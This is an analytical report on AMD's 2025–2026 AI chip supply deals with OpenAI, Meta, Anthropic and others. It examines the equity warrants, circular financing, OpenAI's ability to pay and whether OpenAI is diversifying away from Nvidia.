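In January, OpenAI's order was also by far the largest AMD had announced for these chips. Oracle's initial order was only about a sixth of the gigawatt OpenAI had to buy. By December, Meta's agreement matched OpenAI's in size, but OpenAI was still a large customer relative to AMD's planned output. If it takes 0.5 to 1 gigawatt in 2027, that will be a sixth to a third of the roughly 3 gigawatts AMD's customers plan to deploy.

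The evidence on design favors Meta. Su described Meta as an "early definition customer" for the MI450 series, meaning it helped decide what the chips should be able to do. RTÉ's *AMD clinches second mega chip supply deal, this time with Meta* also reported that Meta contributed to the MI450's design. The only such evidence for OpenAI is Su's general remark at CES about feedback between engineers.

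OpenAI may have more influence on the next generation, the MI500 series. In July, OpenAI's infrastructure chief said the company planned to work with AMD on that series and later chips, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI计划与AMD合作开发MI500系列AI芯片及后续产品*. The executive added that OpenAI had started using Helios racks three months earlier. These were presumably test systems, since AMD did not expect OpenAI's first racks to go online until the fourth quarter. But OpenAI will share its influence on the MI500 with other labs. Su said in November that AMD was tuning the chip with several leading AI labs, which were planning multi-gigawatt deployments, according to Eastmoney.

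In January, it was still unclear whether OpenAI's order would bring in other buyers. Oracle had announced its plans within a month of OpenAI's deal, but Oracle also rents computing power to OpenAI, so its order was poor evidence of independent demand.

### The deals that followed

| Customer | Announced | Size | Planned start | Binding part | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Up to 6 GW | Second half of 2026 | First gigawatt | Up to 160 million AMD shares for OpenAI |
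| Oracle | Autumn 2025 | 50,000 chips at first (about 0.17 GW) | Third quarter of 2026 | Not disclosed | None announced |
| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 GW | Second half of 2026 | First gigawatt | Up to 160 million AMD shares for Meta |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None announced |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | First half of 2027 | Not disclosed | AMD invests up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

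#### Meta

Meta's warrant has the same number of shares, exercise price, purchase requirement and final share-price target as OpenAI's. According to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it runs until February 2031, a few months longer than OpenAI's. Meta added the deal to a purchase agreement it had signed with AMD in May 2023, more than two years before OpenAI signed its own.

The strength of Meta's commitment is as hard to judge as OpenAI's. On the February call, the analyst Mark Lipacis asked Su whether Meta would have to pay for chips it didn't take, and whether it could opt out. Su confirmed that Meta had committed to the first gigawatt but did not say what would happen if it backed out.

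Reuters valued the deal at up to $60 billion over five years, while Chapman put it at up to $100 billion. The lower figure is $10 billion per gigawatt, the smallest amount that fits AMD's forecast of "double-digit billions," so it looks more like a minimum for the full 6 gigawatts than a maximum.

Even the higher figure comes to only $20 billion a year, about 15% of the $135 billion that Meta might spend on AI in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Meta and AMD's $100 billion deal* (2026). Luria expected Meta to keep buying most of its GPUs from Nvidia and thought Broadcom, which helps Meta develop its own chips, would lose the most.

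#### Anthropic

Anthropic agreed in July to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI450 chips in Helios racks, and AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic (AMD, 2026). Tom's Hardware pointed out in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* that the equity runs in the opposite direction to the OpenAI deal, under which OpenAI can become a shareholder in AMD.

AMD and Anthropic also buy from each other. AMD will use Anthropic's model Claude widely in its engineering and product development, and the two companies will use it to speed up work on ROCm. Constantin (2026) reported in *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* that Anthropic was already running the MI355X before it signed the deal.

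#### Microsoft, Oracle and smaller clouds

Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Microsoft said it would deploy Helios "at scale" in its Azure cloud. Kampman (2026), in *Microsoft will deploy AMD’s Helios rack-scale AI accelerator ‘at scale’ on Azure*, reported that Microsoft would both use the racks itself and rent them to customers, but that the size of the purchase was unclear. In August, AMD (2026) also listed the cloud providers Cirrascale, HUMAIN, TensorWave and Vultr among the companies deploying Helios.

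This list exaggerates the number of independent buyers, because TensorWave and perhaps others will rent some of their AMD chips to OpenAI.

Meta and Anthropic are better evidence that demand has spread, because they plan to run their own AI services on the chips. When the analyst Joshua Buchalter asked whether Meta's 6 gigawatts overlapped with OpenAI's, Su said they did not.

### Did OpenAI's order bring in the others?

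AMD's executives predicted in October 2025 that other customers would follow OpenAI, and within ten months Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic had. The order of events fits the prediction, but spending on AI chips was growing so quickly that AMD might have won these customers without OpenAI.

An anchor customer's order could attract other buyers by reassuring them that the chips will work, giving AMD the confidence to reserve more manufacturing capacity, or improving the software. Su said that at least 95% of the software work for Meta's custom chip would carry over to other AMD customers, and ABI Research also expected most of it to transfer. OpenAI uses the standard chip, so its software work should be at least as useful to others.

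OpenAI's order could have reassured Meta, but Meta can't have relied on OpenAI's results with the MI450, because it signed before AMD had sent out samples. Anthropic and Microsoft had more information, since they announced their plans in the week of the July launch, when Helios was in full production.

#### The copied warrant

OpenAI's influence shows most clearly in the terms Meta received. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, said on the February call that Meta's deal looked exactly like OpenAI's. He asked whether Meta would have signed without the same terms or had made them a condition of signing.

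Su replied that AMD had not set out to do something similar with other customers and that the deal had grown out of a long relationship with Meta. Su said that without the agreement, "I think MI450 would have done well."

AMD's agreement with Meta repeats the 160 million shares, one cent and $600 in OpenAI's contract, which very probably served as the template. That would have affected the price of Meta's order, but Meta may have wanted the chips regardless. If Su is right that the MI450 would have done well anyway, Meta may mainly have learned from OpenAI's deal what it could ask for.

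Su said that the Meta deal was still "in the works" when AMD set its long-term financial targets in November 2025, about a month after OpenAI signed. The timing doesn't show whether OpenAI's announcement prompted the talks with Meta or they had already begun.

#### Scarce chips and the wish for a second supplier

Meta's executives gave a different reason for the purchase. Futurum's *Will Meta's Customization of AMD GPUs Empower Personal Agents?* reported that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called the deal an important step "as we diversify our compute." Infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan told reporters that building at Meta's scale required several chip vendors and that all of them ended up with "sort of a seat at the table," according to RTÉ.

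Meta had announced a large purchase from Nvidia only a week before its AMD deal, was developing its own chips, and was in talks with Google about using Google's AI processors. It was already seeking chips from several sources, so it hardly needed OpenAI's example to buy from AMD.

Peddie argued in *AMD and Meta announce $60B, 6 GW AI partnership* that Nvidia's limited supply also pushed buyers toward AMD. Prickett Morgan (2026) wrote in *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money* that the biggest buyers "desperately want an alternative" so that they can put pressure on Nvidia and reduce the risk of shortages. According to ABI Research, Nvidia and AMD were the only large established chipmakers that could offer a mature AI system to a broad range of customers.

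#### AMD's own record

Customers may also have chosen AMD because they liked its chips. Prickett Morgan considered AMD's hardware "without question competitive" with Nvidia's, from chips to whole racks. Meta had already deployed hundreds of megawatts of the MI300 and MI350 series, and Anthropic had experience with the MI355X. Both could judge AMD's chips from their own data centers, and Meta probably knew the chips better than OpenAI did.

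However, there is no sign that AMD beat Nvidia in a direct contest for Meta's order. The analyst Harsh Kumar asked Su on the February call whether the deal had come out of a "bake off" with other suppliers. Su described a collaboration that began with Meta's workloads and didn't mention any competitors.

Shortage and diversification best explain Meta's purchase, since Meta was placing large orders elsewhere at the same time. Direct experience with the previous chip probably also mattered for Anthropic. OpenAI's order may have made AMD look safer to both companies, but neither the timing nor the contracts show how much difference it made.

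### Did AMD's shares buy the demand?

AMD promised shares to its customers, which is odd if they were so keen on its chips. On the Meta call, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Su why AMD needed to give up 10% of its equity if the product was so good, and whether every MI450 customer would now demand the same. He estimated that AMD was giving away about $30 billion in stock for $30 billion to $35 billion in net income, which seemed to him like "an even swap."

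Su answered that the deal would raise AMD's earnings per share, and that deploying chips on this scale would also bring in revenue, improve the software and help AMD plan future products. Shareholders would also gain if AMD's stock reached the targets. Su did not expect every customer to get such terms, since few were as large as Meta, which she called one of AMD's "defining partnerships."

The claim about earnings per share is plausible but doesn't resolve Arya's question. Issuing 160 million shares would increase AMD's share count by about 10%, so its profit would have to rise by the same proportion to keep earnings per share level. At AMD's profit in the third quarter of 2026, that is roughly $1 billion a year. Arya's estimate for the Meta deal comes to at least $6 billion a year over five years, so AMD is much better off with the deal than with no sale. But if Meta would have bought the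 chips without the warrant, AMD could have earned that profit without issuing the shares.

#### Britzman's objection

Matt Britzman, an analyst at the British investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown, told Reuters that having to give up a 10% stake suggested AMD "could be struggling to generate organic demand," meaning sales made without special inducements. He also called the deal a vote of confidence in AMD's next chips, but noted that Nvidia didn't need to offer its customers equity. Peddie agreed that organic demand looked weak at AMD's prices.

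Nvidia and AMD both use their financial strength to support sales. Nvidia has invested in some of its customers, as ABI Research noted, and receives a stake in them in return. Unlike AMD, it doesn't give customers its own shares.

A discount for an early buyer does not prove that a product is weak. OpenAI took a risk on an untested rack and lent AMD its name, as an anchor tenant does for a shopping center, and AMD had reason to pay for that. This argument is weaker for Meta, which received the same number of shares after OpenAI had signed. The Meta deal gave AMD a custom chip project and a second very large buyer, but AMD no longer needed someone to go first.

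#### Evidence from the later deals

AMD offered Anthropic a much cheaper incentive than it offered Meta or OpenAI. The stock it promised Meta was worth about $5 billion per gigawatt by Arya's estimate, and the stock it promised OpenAI was worth $4.4 billion per gigawatt at the share price before signing. AMD's investment in Anthropic comes to at most $2.5 billion per gigawatt, and AMD gets Anthropic shares in return. This suggests AMD's bargaining position had improved by July. Anthropic may also have preferred cash it could spend immediately to shares it might receive years later.

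Barchart's *Why This Analyst Is Still Pounding the Table on AMD Stock* argued in March 2026 that warrants would not be part of every deal. The Anthropic agreement confirms this, as do the purchases by Microsoft and Oracle, for which AMD announced no equity at all. At least some customers evidently want the chips even without an equity incentive.

However, each of AMD's three disclosed gigawatt-scale agreements came with equity. AMD's statement in November that demand exceeded supply doesn't rule out Britzman's explanation, because that demand included the orders from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. If each of them deployed between half a gigawatt and a gigawatt in 2027, together they would account for between half and all of the 3 gigawatts planned for the year. A gigawatt-scale order from Microsoft without any shares or investment would be much stronger evidence that AMD can sell its chips on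 their merits.

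## Circular financing and OpenAI's ability to pay

Critics describe deals like AMD's as circular financing, in which a supplier gives money or shares to a customer that buys its products. The supplier reports a sale but has covered part of the customer's cost, so its revenue can overstate the demand for AI. AMD's deal with OpenAI fits the definition, but AMD issues no shares until it has delivered a full gigawatt of chips, so OpenAI has to find the money for that gigawatt elsewhere. It can probably do so, but its plans for the rest of the decade depend on very fast growth and much new funding.

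### Cash, shares and credit

Circular financing takes three main forms:

- Cash investment: the supplier buys a stake in its customer, which can spend the money on the supplier's products. AMD's commitment to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic is an example, and Nvidia has invested in OpenAI.
- Shares for purchases: the supplier gives the customer its own shares as the customer buys. AMD's agreements with OpenAI and Meta work this way.
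- Vendor credit: the supplier lends to the customer, lets it pay later, or guarantees its debts to someone else.

A supplier that invests cash in a customer can lose the whole investment if the customer fails, and one that gives credit may never receive payment for products it has delivered. AMD risks less with OpenAI because it gives shares only for completed purchases. But AMD's shareholders bear the cost of those shares even if OpenAI thrives.

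AMD has announced no loan or guarantee for OpenAI, though the unpublished purchase agreement could give OpenAI extra time to pay. AMD's venture arm has also made a small cash investment in TensorWave, which will rent AMD chips to OpenAI.

### Is the AMD deal a loop?

Applied to AMD and OpenAI, the criticism has three steps:

1. AMD's shares help OpenAI pay for AMD's chips.
2. OpenAI's orders raise AMD's share price.
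3. The higher price makes OpenAI's shares worth more, so it can afford more chips.

If all of this were true, orders and share prices could keep rising for a while with little money from people who use AI.

#### Do the shares pay for the chips?

OpenAI can't use the AMD shares it expects to earn to pay for the first gigawatt, which would cost roughly $20 billion to $22 billion at the reported price of a Helios rack, because it receives no shares until AMD has delivered that gigawatt. Even then, OpenAI has to meet further conditions, and AMD expects to say more about the timing during 2027, according to Colliander. A bank might lend against the expected shares, but it would have to accept the risk that OpenAI never earns them.

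OpenAI could sell its first tranche of AMD shares and put the proceeds toward the second gigawatt of chips. AMD's shareholders would then indirectly finance some of AMD's sales.

The order of events is less reassuring if OpenAI rents the chips. If a cloud company buys them as an authorized purchaser, OpenAI could receive AMD shares for them long before it finishes paying the rent.

#### Do OpenAI's orders lift AMD's share price?

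AMD's stock jumped when the companies announced the deal in October 2025, when investors often rewarded companies for doing business with OpenAI. According to Sherwood News' *Technology stocks suffer after WSJ reports that OpenAI has missed key revenue*, the association had become a burden by April 2026. AMD fell about 4% in early trading after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and users.

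A similar report on 4 December sent AMD's shares down nearly 8%, according to International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles Nearly 8% as Report on OpenAI Revenue Shortfall Hits* (2026). At the late-November share price, that drop would be a loss of about $59 billion in market value, comparable to the gross profit AMD might earn on all 6 gigawatts. Investors were therefore probably worried about AI spending in general, not only about OpenAI's order.

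Nvidia fell almost as far that day, but it also faced a report that it might delay a regulatory filing, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). It is hard to tell how much of AMD's fall came from OpenAI and how much from the wider sell-off.

#### Does a higher share price lead to more orders?

A higher price gives OpenAI a stronger reason to buy more chips, but no cash until it can claim and sell a tranche.

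Bad news about OpenAI also tends to pull down AMD's stock, so the shares lose value just when OpenAI needs money, which bankers call wrong-way risk. An 8% fall from the late-November price would cut the value of the 160 million shares by $5.8 billion.

The financing loop therefore exists, but it is slow and incomplete. Someone outside the loop has to pay for the first gigawatt, and for the buildings and electricity at every stage.

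### The deal as a rebate

Supporters of the deal can describe it as an ordinary volume rebate. Many suppliers return part of the price to customers who buy more than an agreed amount, and this is not usually called circular. Paying the rebate in stock saves AMD cash and gives OpenAI a reason to help AMD succeed, for instance by improving software that other customers can use. Futuriom's *AMD Expands Market With OpenAI Deal* (2025) conceded that AMD was trading equity for business but considered it a savvy way to keep up with Nvidia.

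The defense is right about the order of payment but weaker on the size of the rebate, which grows with AMD's share price and could exceed AMD's profit on the chips. The two companies' interests may also align only briefly, since OpenAI can sell its shares soon after receiving them.

The cost is also harder to see than an ordinary rebate's, because AMD apparently records increases in the warrants' value below operating profit. Colliander wrote that AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, expects these quarterly revaluations to grow.

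Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research told Reuters that the incentives probably mattered for some of AMD's sales, but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more.

### Marvell's warrant for Google

In August 2026 the chipmaker Marvell gave Google a warrant as part of a deal to help develop custom chips for Google, BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026) reported. It covers up to 58.97 million Marvell shares, worth about $12.2 billion at the exercise price, according to Law360's *Google Gets $12.2B Option To Buy Stake In Chipmaker Marvell*. That works out at

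$12.18 billion / 58.97 million = about $207 per share.

Google would have to pay this price per share, while OpenAI would pay one cent. The $12.2 billion is therefore the amount Google would spend on the shares. If Marvell's stock rose 50% above the exercise price, Google would gain about $6.1 billion. With a one-cent warrant like OpenAI's, it would gain $18.3 billion.

| | Marvell and Google | AMD and OpenAI |
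|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of shares | 58.97 million | 160 million |
| Price per share | About $207 | $0.01 |
| What the chipmaker receives for all the shares | $12.2 billion | $1.6 million |
| When the customer gains | If the stock is above $207 | At almost any share price |

If AMD had set the exercise price at $165, its share price just before signing, OpenAI's warrant would have yielded at most $51 billion at the early-November price of $484, instead of $77 billion. To exercise it, OpenAI would have had to either pay AMD $26 billion in cash, which it would have needed to raise at least briefly, or give up some of the shares in a cashless exercise.

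Google can also pay for chips out of its large profits. With OpenAI, the more pressing question is whether it can pay at all.

### OpenAI's finances in late 2026

OpenAI's revenue is growing quickly, but the company still spends far more than it earns. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that it spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026.

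In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half from the previous quarter, to $10 billion. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion in stock given to employees, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The Financial Times reported a loss of $13.5 billion, which includes the stock. On that basis, OpenAI's costs were $23.5 billion, and revenue covered about 43% of them.

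The adjusted loss was 109% of revenue, down from 150% in the second quarter, so revenue was catching up with costs. But OpenAI's annualized revenue, a projection of a full year's revenue from recent sales, was still about $50 billion at the end of November. It had hardly changed since September, and the company was nearly 20% behind its expectations for the fourth quarter, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarized in Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

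Annualized revenue is also easy to get wrong. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's figure of about $50 billion was $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month earlier.

#### Cash

Cash burn is how much more a company spends than its business brings in, before new funding. It differs from the operating loss, which includes, for example, the expense of giving employees stock, even though that uses no cash. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

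The 2027 forecast assumes revenue will triple to about $105 billion. To reach that, OpenAI's average monthly revenue would have to be more than twice its November level. If revenue came in 20% lower and OpenAI didn't cut spending, its cash burn would rise from $40 billion to about $61 billion.

OpenAI told the Journal that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If it can spend all of that, it should have enough money to last through 2027 even with weaker revenue, which would make a near-term default on the first gigawatt of AMD chips unlikely.

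The later years are harder to finance. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI projected cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 through 2030 in a July presentation. Subtracting the latest forecasts for 2026 and 2027 leaves about $193 billion of cash burn for 2028 to 2030. OpenAI might have around $75 billion left by the end of 2027, so it would need to raise roughly $120 billion more. OpenAI also assumed in the July projection that revenue would reach $350 billion in 2030, ten times the 2026 figure.

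#### Funding and the stock-market listing

OpenAI found it harder to raise money in the autumn of 2026. In September, it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion, and it gave investors more time to commit the rest (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, citing the Financial Times).

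OpenAI also plans to borrow, but its lack of a credit rating from the major agencies makes borrowing expensive (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

A stock-market listing could bring in much more. Anthropic raised over $90 billion when it went public in November. In April, CNBC expected OpenAI to list as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, but OpenAI has since postponed its planned listing to the first half of 2027. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improves.

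#### Total computing commitments

Several totals for OpenAI's computing plans are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Amount | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About $600 billion | Public target for spending on computing by 2030 | February 2026 |
| About $856 billion | Projected spending on computing and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 | July 2026 |
| About $750 billion | Estimated commitments for computing capacity through 2030 | December 2026 |

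Stan cautioned that some of the increase from February to July may come from including infrastructure. The $750 billion figure matters most to OpenAI's suppliers, though OpenAI may be able to renegotiate or cancel parts of it.

AMD accounts for a small part of these plans. The first gigawatt of chips, at $20 billion to $22 billion, would be less than 3% of $750 billion. All 6 gigawatts would be about 16% to 18%, but OpenAI hasn't committed to the other five, so it could buy less from AMD without breaking their agreement. That may make its AMD purchases easier to cut than those under firmer contracts.

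### Who pays when OpenAI rents its chips

OpenAI had no debt in mid-2026 and was spending only $46 million a quarter on buildings and equipment, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). That amount would buy about nine Helios racks. Other companies buy most of the hardware and rent it to OpenAI.

In a typical arrangement, a cloud company (the host) signs a multiyear contract with OpenAI and borrows against the promised rent. It buys the chips and houses them in its data center. The host pays AMD around the time of delivery and recovers its costs from OpenAI's rent over the following years. The host's investors and lenders carry the capital cost in the meantime.

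TensorWave's six-year contract is an example. Suppose it borrowed $7.6 billion, a fairly low estimate of the chips' cost, at 10% interest, and repaid the loan in equal annual installments over six years. It would owe about $1.75 billion a year, or $10.5 billion in total, before paying for power, buildings and staff. TensorWave's actual financing terms are not public.

Renting spreads out OpenAI's payments for the chips, but OpenAI still bears much of their cost through its rent. Lenders will charge a host more interest if they doubt that OpenAI can pay, and the host will try to pass the increase on to OpenAI.

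Partner financing also makes OpenAI's obligations look smaller than they are. Stan pointed out that OpenAI's forecast cash burn fell between May and July, even though its planned computing spending was above the February target, because partners were financing much of the construction. OpenAI is still obliged to pay the future rent, even if it reports no debt.

### What happens if OpenAI cuts its plans

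In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported concerns within OpenAI that the company might struggle to support its spending on AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Around the same time, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI and Oracle had apparently shelved an expansion of their data center campus in Abilene, Texas, after disagreeing over financing. Oracle accounted for about half of OpenAI's computing commitments, and its shares fell more than 7% in a day.

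For the AMD chips, the losses would depend on how far a project had progressed.

| OpenAI's decision | OpenAI | Host | Lenders | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't buy the optional 5 gigawatts | Gives up the shares that depend on them | Loses possible future business | No direct loss | Loses expected sales but issues fewer shares |
| It cancels a project before the chips arrive | May owe a cancellation fee | May have leases and half-finished buildings without a tenant | May have financed those buildings | Has to find another buyer |
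| It stops paying for racks that are running | Loses the computing power and may owe the remaining rent | Has to find new tenants, perhaps at lower rents | May not recover the full loan | Keeps the money from the sale |

The last case would be the most dangerous for a small host. In the TensorWave example, the company would still owe about $5.5 billion after two years. If the chips had lost half their value by then, selling them would raise only $3.8 billion, $1.7 billion less than the debt. TensorWave's shareholders would lose their money before its lenders did. A large company such as Microsoft could absorb a similar loss or use the racks itself.

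Much would depend on whether other customers wanted the capacity. In November, AMD's customers were asking for more chips than it could supply, which suggests another AI company might take over the racks. But around the beginning of December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If OpenAI cut back because demand for AI had weakened everywhere, the host would be looking for tenants at the same time as its competitors.

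AMD would not have to refund the host for chips it had already sold, but it could lose part of its stake in TensorWave. It would have more trouble selling new chips if customers could rent existing ones cheaply, and it could be left with some of the components it had bought for future orders. AMD would have issued fewer shares to OpenAI, which would reduce the loss to its shareholders, though those shares would probably be worth less by then.

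## Whether OpenAI is moving away from Nvidia

OpenAI shows no sign of buying less from Nvidia. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the rent on a huge campus in Ohio where OpenAI will use almost only Nvidia chips. But OpenAI has also arranged for AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras and Amazon to supply part of its growth, so Nvidia's share of its computing should fall from nearly 100%. AMD still supplies probably less than 3% of the computing power OpenAI has running.

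### Four meanings of diversification

Diversification means spreading purchases over several suppliers. Applied to OpenAI and Nvidia, the word can describe four different outcomes:

- Lower purchases: OpenAI buys fewer Nvidia chips than before.
- A lower share: Nvidia provides a smaller part of OpenAI's computing, even if OpenAI buys more of its chips every year.
- Bargaining power: Nvidia has to offer better terms because OpenAI could credibly buy elsewhere.
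- Resilience: OpenAI can keep running and growing if one supplier fails.

OpenAI could reduce Nvidia's share of its computing while using more Nvidia chips. For example, if it grew from 2 gigawatts of computing, all from Nvidia, to 10 gigawatts, half from Nvidia, Nvidia's share would halve, but the capacity it supplied would rise from 2 to 5 gigawatts.

OpenAI can gain bargaining power over Nvidia without buying a rival's chips, as long as Nvidia believes it might buy them. Resilience requires much more, because OpenAI must have chips from a second source (a supplier that can replace or supplement the main one) working before anything goes wrong.

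### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI gets chips through agreements with chipmakers and contracts with cloud companies, and the two overlap. A cloud company may use Nvidia's chips, AMD's, or its own, such as Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit).

| Supplier | Announced | Size | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | September 2025 | At least 10 GW | No, a letter of intent | Main supplier, but with a different investment plan |
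| Nvidia chips at the Ohio campus | August 2026 | About 4.25 GW | Yes, through 20-year leases | First phase expected between early 2028 and January 2029 |
| AMD | October 2025 | Up to 6 GW | First gigawatt only | First racks running |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 GW of OpenAI's custom accelerator | No, a term sheet when announced | First chip designed and tested |
| Cerebras | January 2026 | 0.75 GW | Yes | Partly in use, with the rest due by 2028 |
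| Oracle | July 2025 | 4.5 GW, mostly Nvidia chips | Yes | Partly in use |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services | Yes | In use |
| Amazon | November 2025, expanded February 2026 | $138 billion, including about 2 GW of Trainium | Yes | Partly in use |
| Google | October 2026 (TPUs) | Not known | Not known | A reported plan to buy |

The table leaves out smaller clouds such as CoreWeave, which rents Nvidia chips to OpenAI.

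The Google entry is the weakest because The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* relied on one unnamed person and gave no terms. But the two companies were already becoming closer. A week earlier, OpenAI had said it would offer its models through Google's cloud, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI собралась закупать ИИ-чипы Google, чтобы меньше зависеть от Nvidia* (2026).

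#### AMD's share

AMD looks much more important in OpenAI's announcements than in its data centers. Adding up the plans that specify a type of chip gives

10 (Nvidia) + 10 (Broadcom) + 6 (AMD) + 2 (Trainium) + 0.75 (Cerebras) = 28.75 GW

and AMD's 6 gigawatts are 21% of that. But this total includes Nvidia's letter of intent, Broadcom's term sheet and the five AMD gigawatts that OpenAI doesn't have to buy.

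OpenAI's signed commitments with a known capacity total about 12.5 gigawatts: the Ohio campus, Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts, Trainium, Cerebras and the first gigawatt from AMD. AMD's share is 8%. If all of Oracle's chips for OpenAI come from Nvidia, Nvidia's share is 70%. Including the Microsoft contract, which specifies dollars instead of gigawatts, would probably reduce AMD's share.

The calculation for what is already running requires two guesses. The first is that OpenAI's computing capacity doubled in 2026, from the 1.9 gigawatts or so that OpenAI said it had at the end of 2025 to 3.8 gigawatts. The second is that OpenAI has 100 to 400 Helios racks, which would be consistent with AMD's shipments.

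| What is counted | Total | AMD | AMD's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced plans by type of chip | 28.75 GW | 6 GW | 21% |
| Signed commitments of known size | 12.5 GW | 1 GW | 8% |
| Running in late 2026, on the assumptions above | 3.8 GW | 0.02–0.1 GW | 0.6–2.6% |

If OpenAI's computing tripled in 2026, as it had in the previous two years, AMD's share would be even smaller. That share should rise in 2027, when TensorWave's first sites and more of the initial gigawatt come online.

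### What became of Nvidia's $100 billion plan

Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent in September 2025, two weeks before the AMD deal. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would have invested up to $100 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion as each gigawatt went into service.

In November 2025 Nvidia still listed the 10-gigawatt partnership among its quarterly highlights, but the two companies never carried out the original investment plan. In early 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to buy a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, as Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reported. OpenAI said at the time that it would use 5 gigawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, 3 for inference and 2 for training.

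Nvidia may be paying for its $30 billion stake in OpenAI in installments. According to NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its August quarterly report, it added a net $31.0 billion of shares in private companies between late January and late July. Nvidia could have paid the full $30 billion by then only if it had invested very little in other private companies. It had also committed to $25 billion of further investments, some of them in AI developers.

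In the same filing, Nvidia describes an obligation it took on in August that is much larger than its $30 billion stake, so the drop from $100 billion may not be a retreat.

#### The Ohio guarantee

An OpenAI affiliate will lease about 4.25 gigawatts for 20 years at a campus SB Energy is building in Pike County, Ohio. Because OpenAI has no satisfactory credit rating, Nvidia has promised to cover up to $105 billion of certain lease and power payments if it defaults.

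The campus will open in nine phases, and each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for that phase begins. Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, which runs from early 2028 to January 2029. Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.

In exchange, the site will "exclusively host NVIDIA AI infrastructure, subject to limited exceptions." Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts there, which would bring the total to about 8 gigawatts.

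Nvidia could therefore have up to $135 billion at stake in OpenAI, counting the shares and the guarantees, compared with $100 billion under the original plan. Nvidia pays for the shares up front, but it pays under the guarantees, which are a form of vendor credit, only if OpenAI fails to.

Nvidia's exclusivity at the Ohio site matters more for OpenAI's diversification than the money does. OpenAI is adding suppliers elsewhere, but this is its largest disclosed new site. The leases cover more than four times the gigawatt that OpenAI has to buy from AMD, and they run for 20 years, long enough for several generations of chips. The filing doesn't specify the limited exceptions to the exclusivity, or whether it continues if the guarantees end early.

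### Does AMD make OpenAI less dependent?

The argument that OpenAI is moving away from Nvidia rests on the assumptions that OpenAI depended on Nvidia to begin with, that AMD's chips replace Nvidia's, that OpenAI can move its work between the two, and that a second supplier lowers its costs or risks.

#### How much OpenAI depended on Nvidia

OpenAI depended on Nvidia almost completely. In February 2026 Sachin Katti, who then ran its computing strategy, wrote that the company's entire fleet ran on Nvidia GPUs. That was a slight exaggeration, since OpenAI had made limited use of AMD's earlier chips. Katti called Nvidia the core of OpenAI's systems and described AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras as an expansion around it.

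Most of this dependence ran through cloud companies. In its August filing, Nvidia estimated that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so Nvidia almost certainly meant OpenAI.

Nvidia also needs OpenAI, but less than it did in 2025, when OpenAI's threat to leave would have worried it more. NVIDIA (2026) said in August that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout," presumably OpenAI, and that several leading labs were now expanding at once. NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October, up 110% from a year earlier. That is almost 13 times AMD's data center revenue in its third quarter.

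#### Replacement or addition

OpenAI has presented AMD as an addition to Nvidia. On the day the companies announced the deal, Altman wrote on X that it was "all incremental to our work with NVIDIA" and that OpenAI planned to buy more from Nvidia over time. In the joint announcement, OpenAI called AMD "a core strategic compute partner" and did not mention replacing another supplier.

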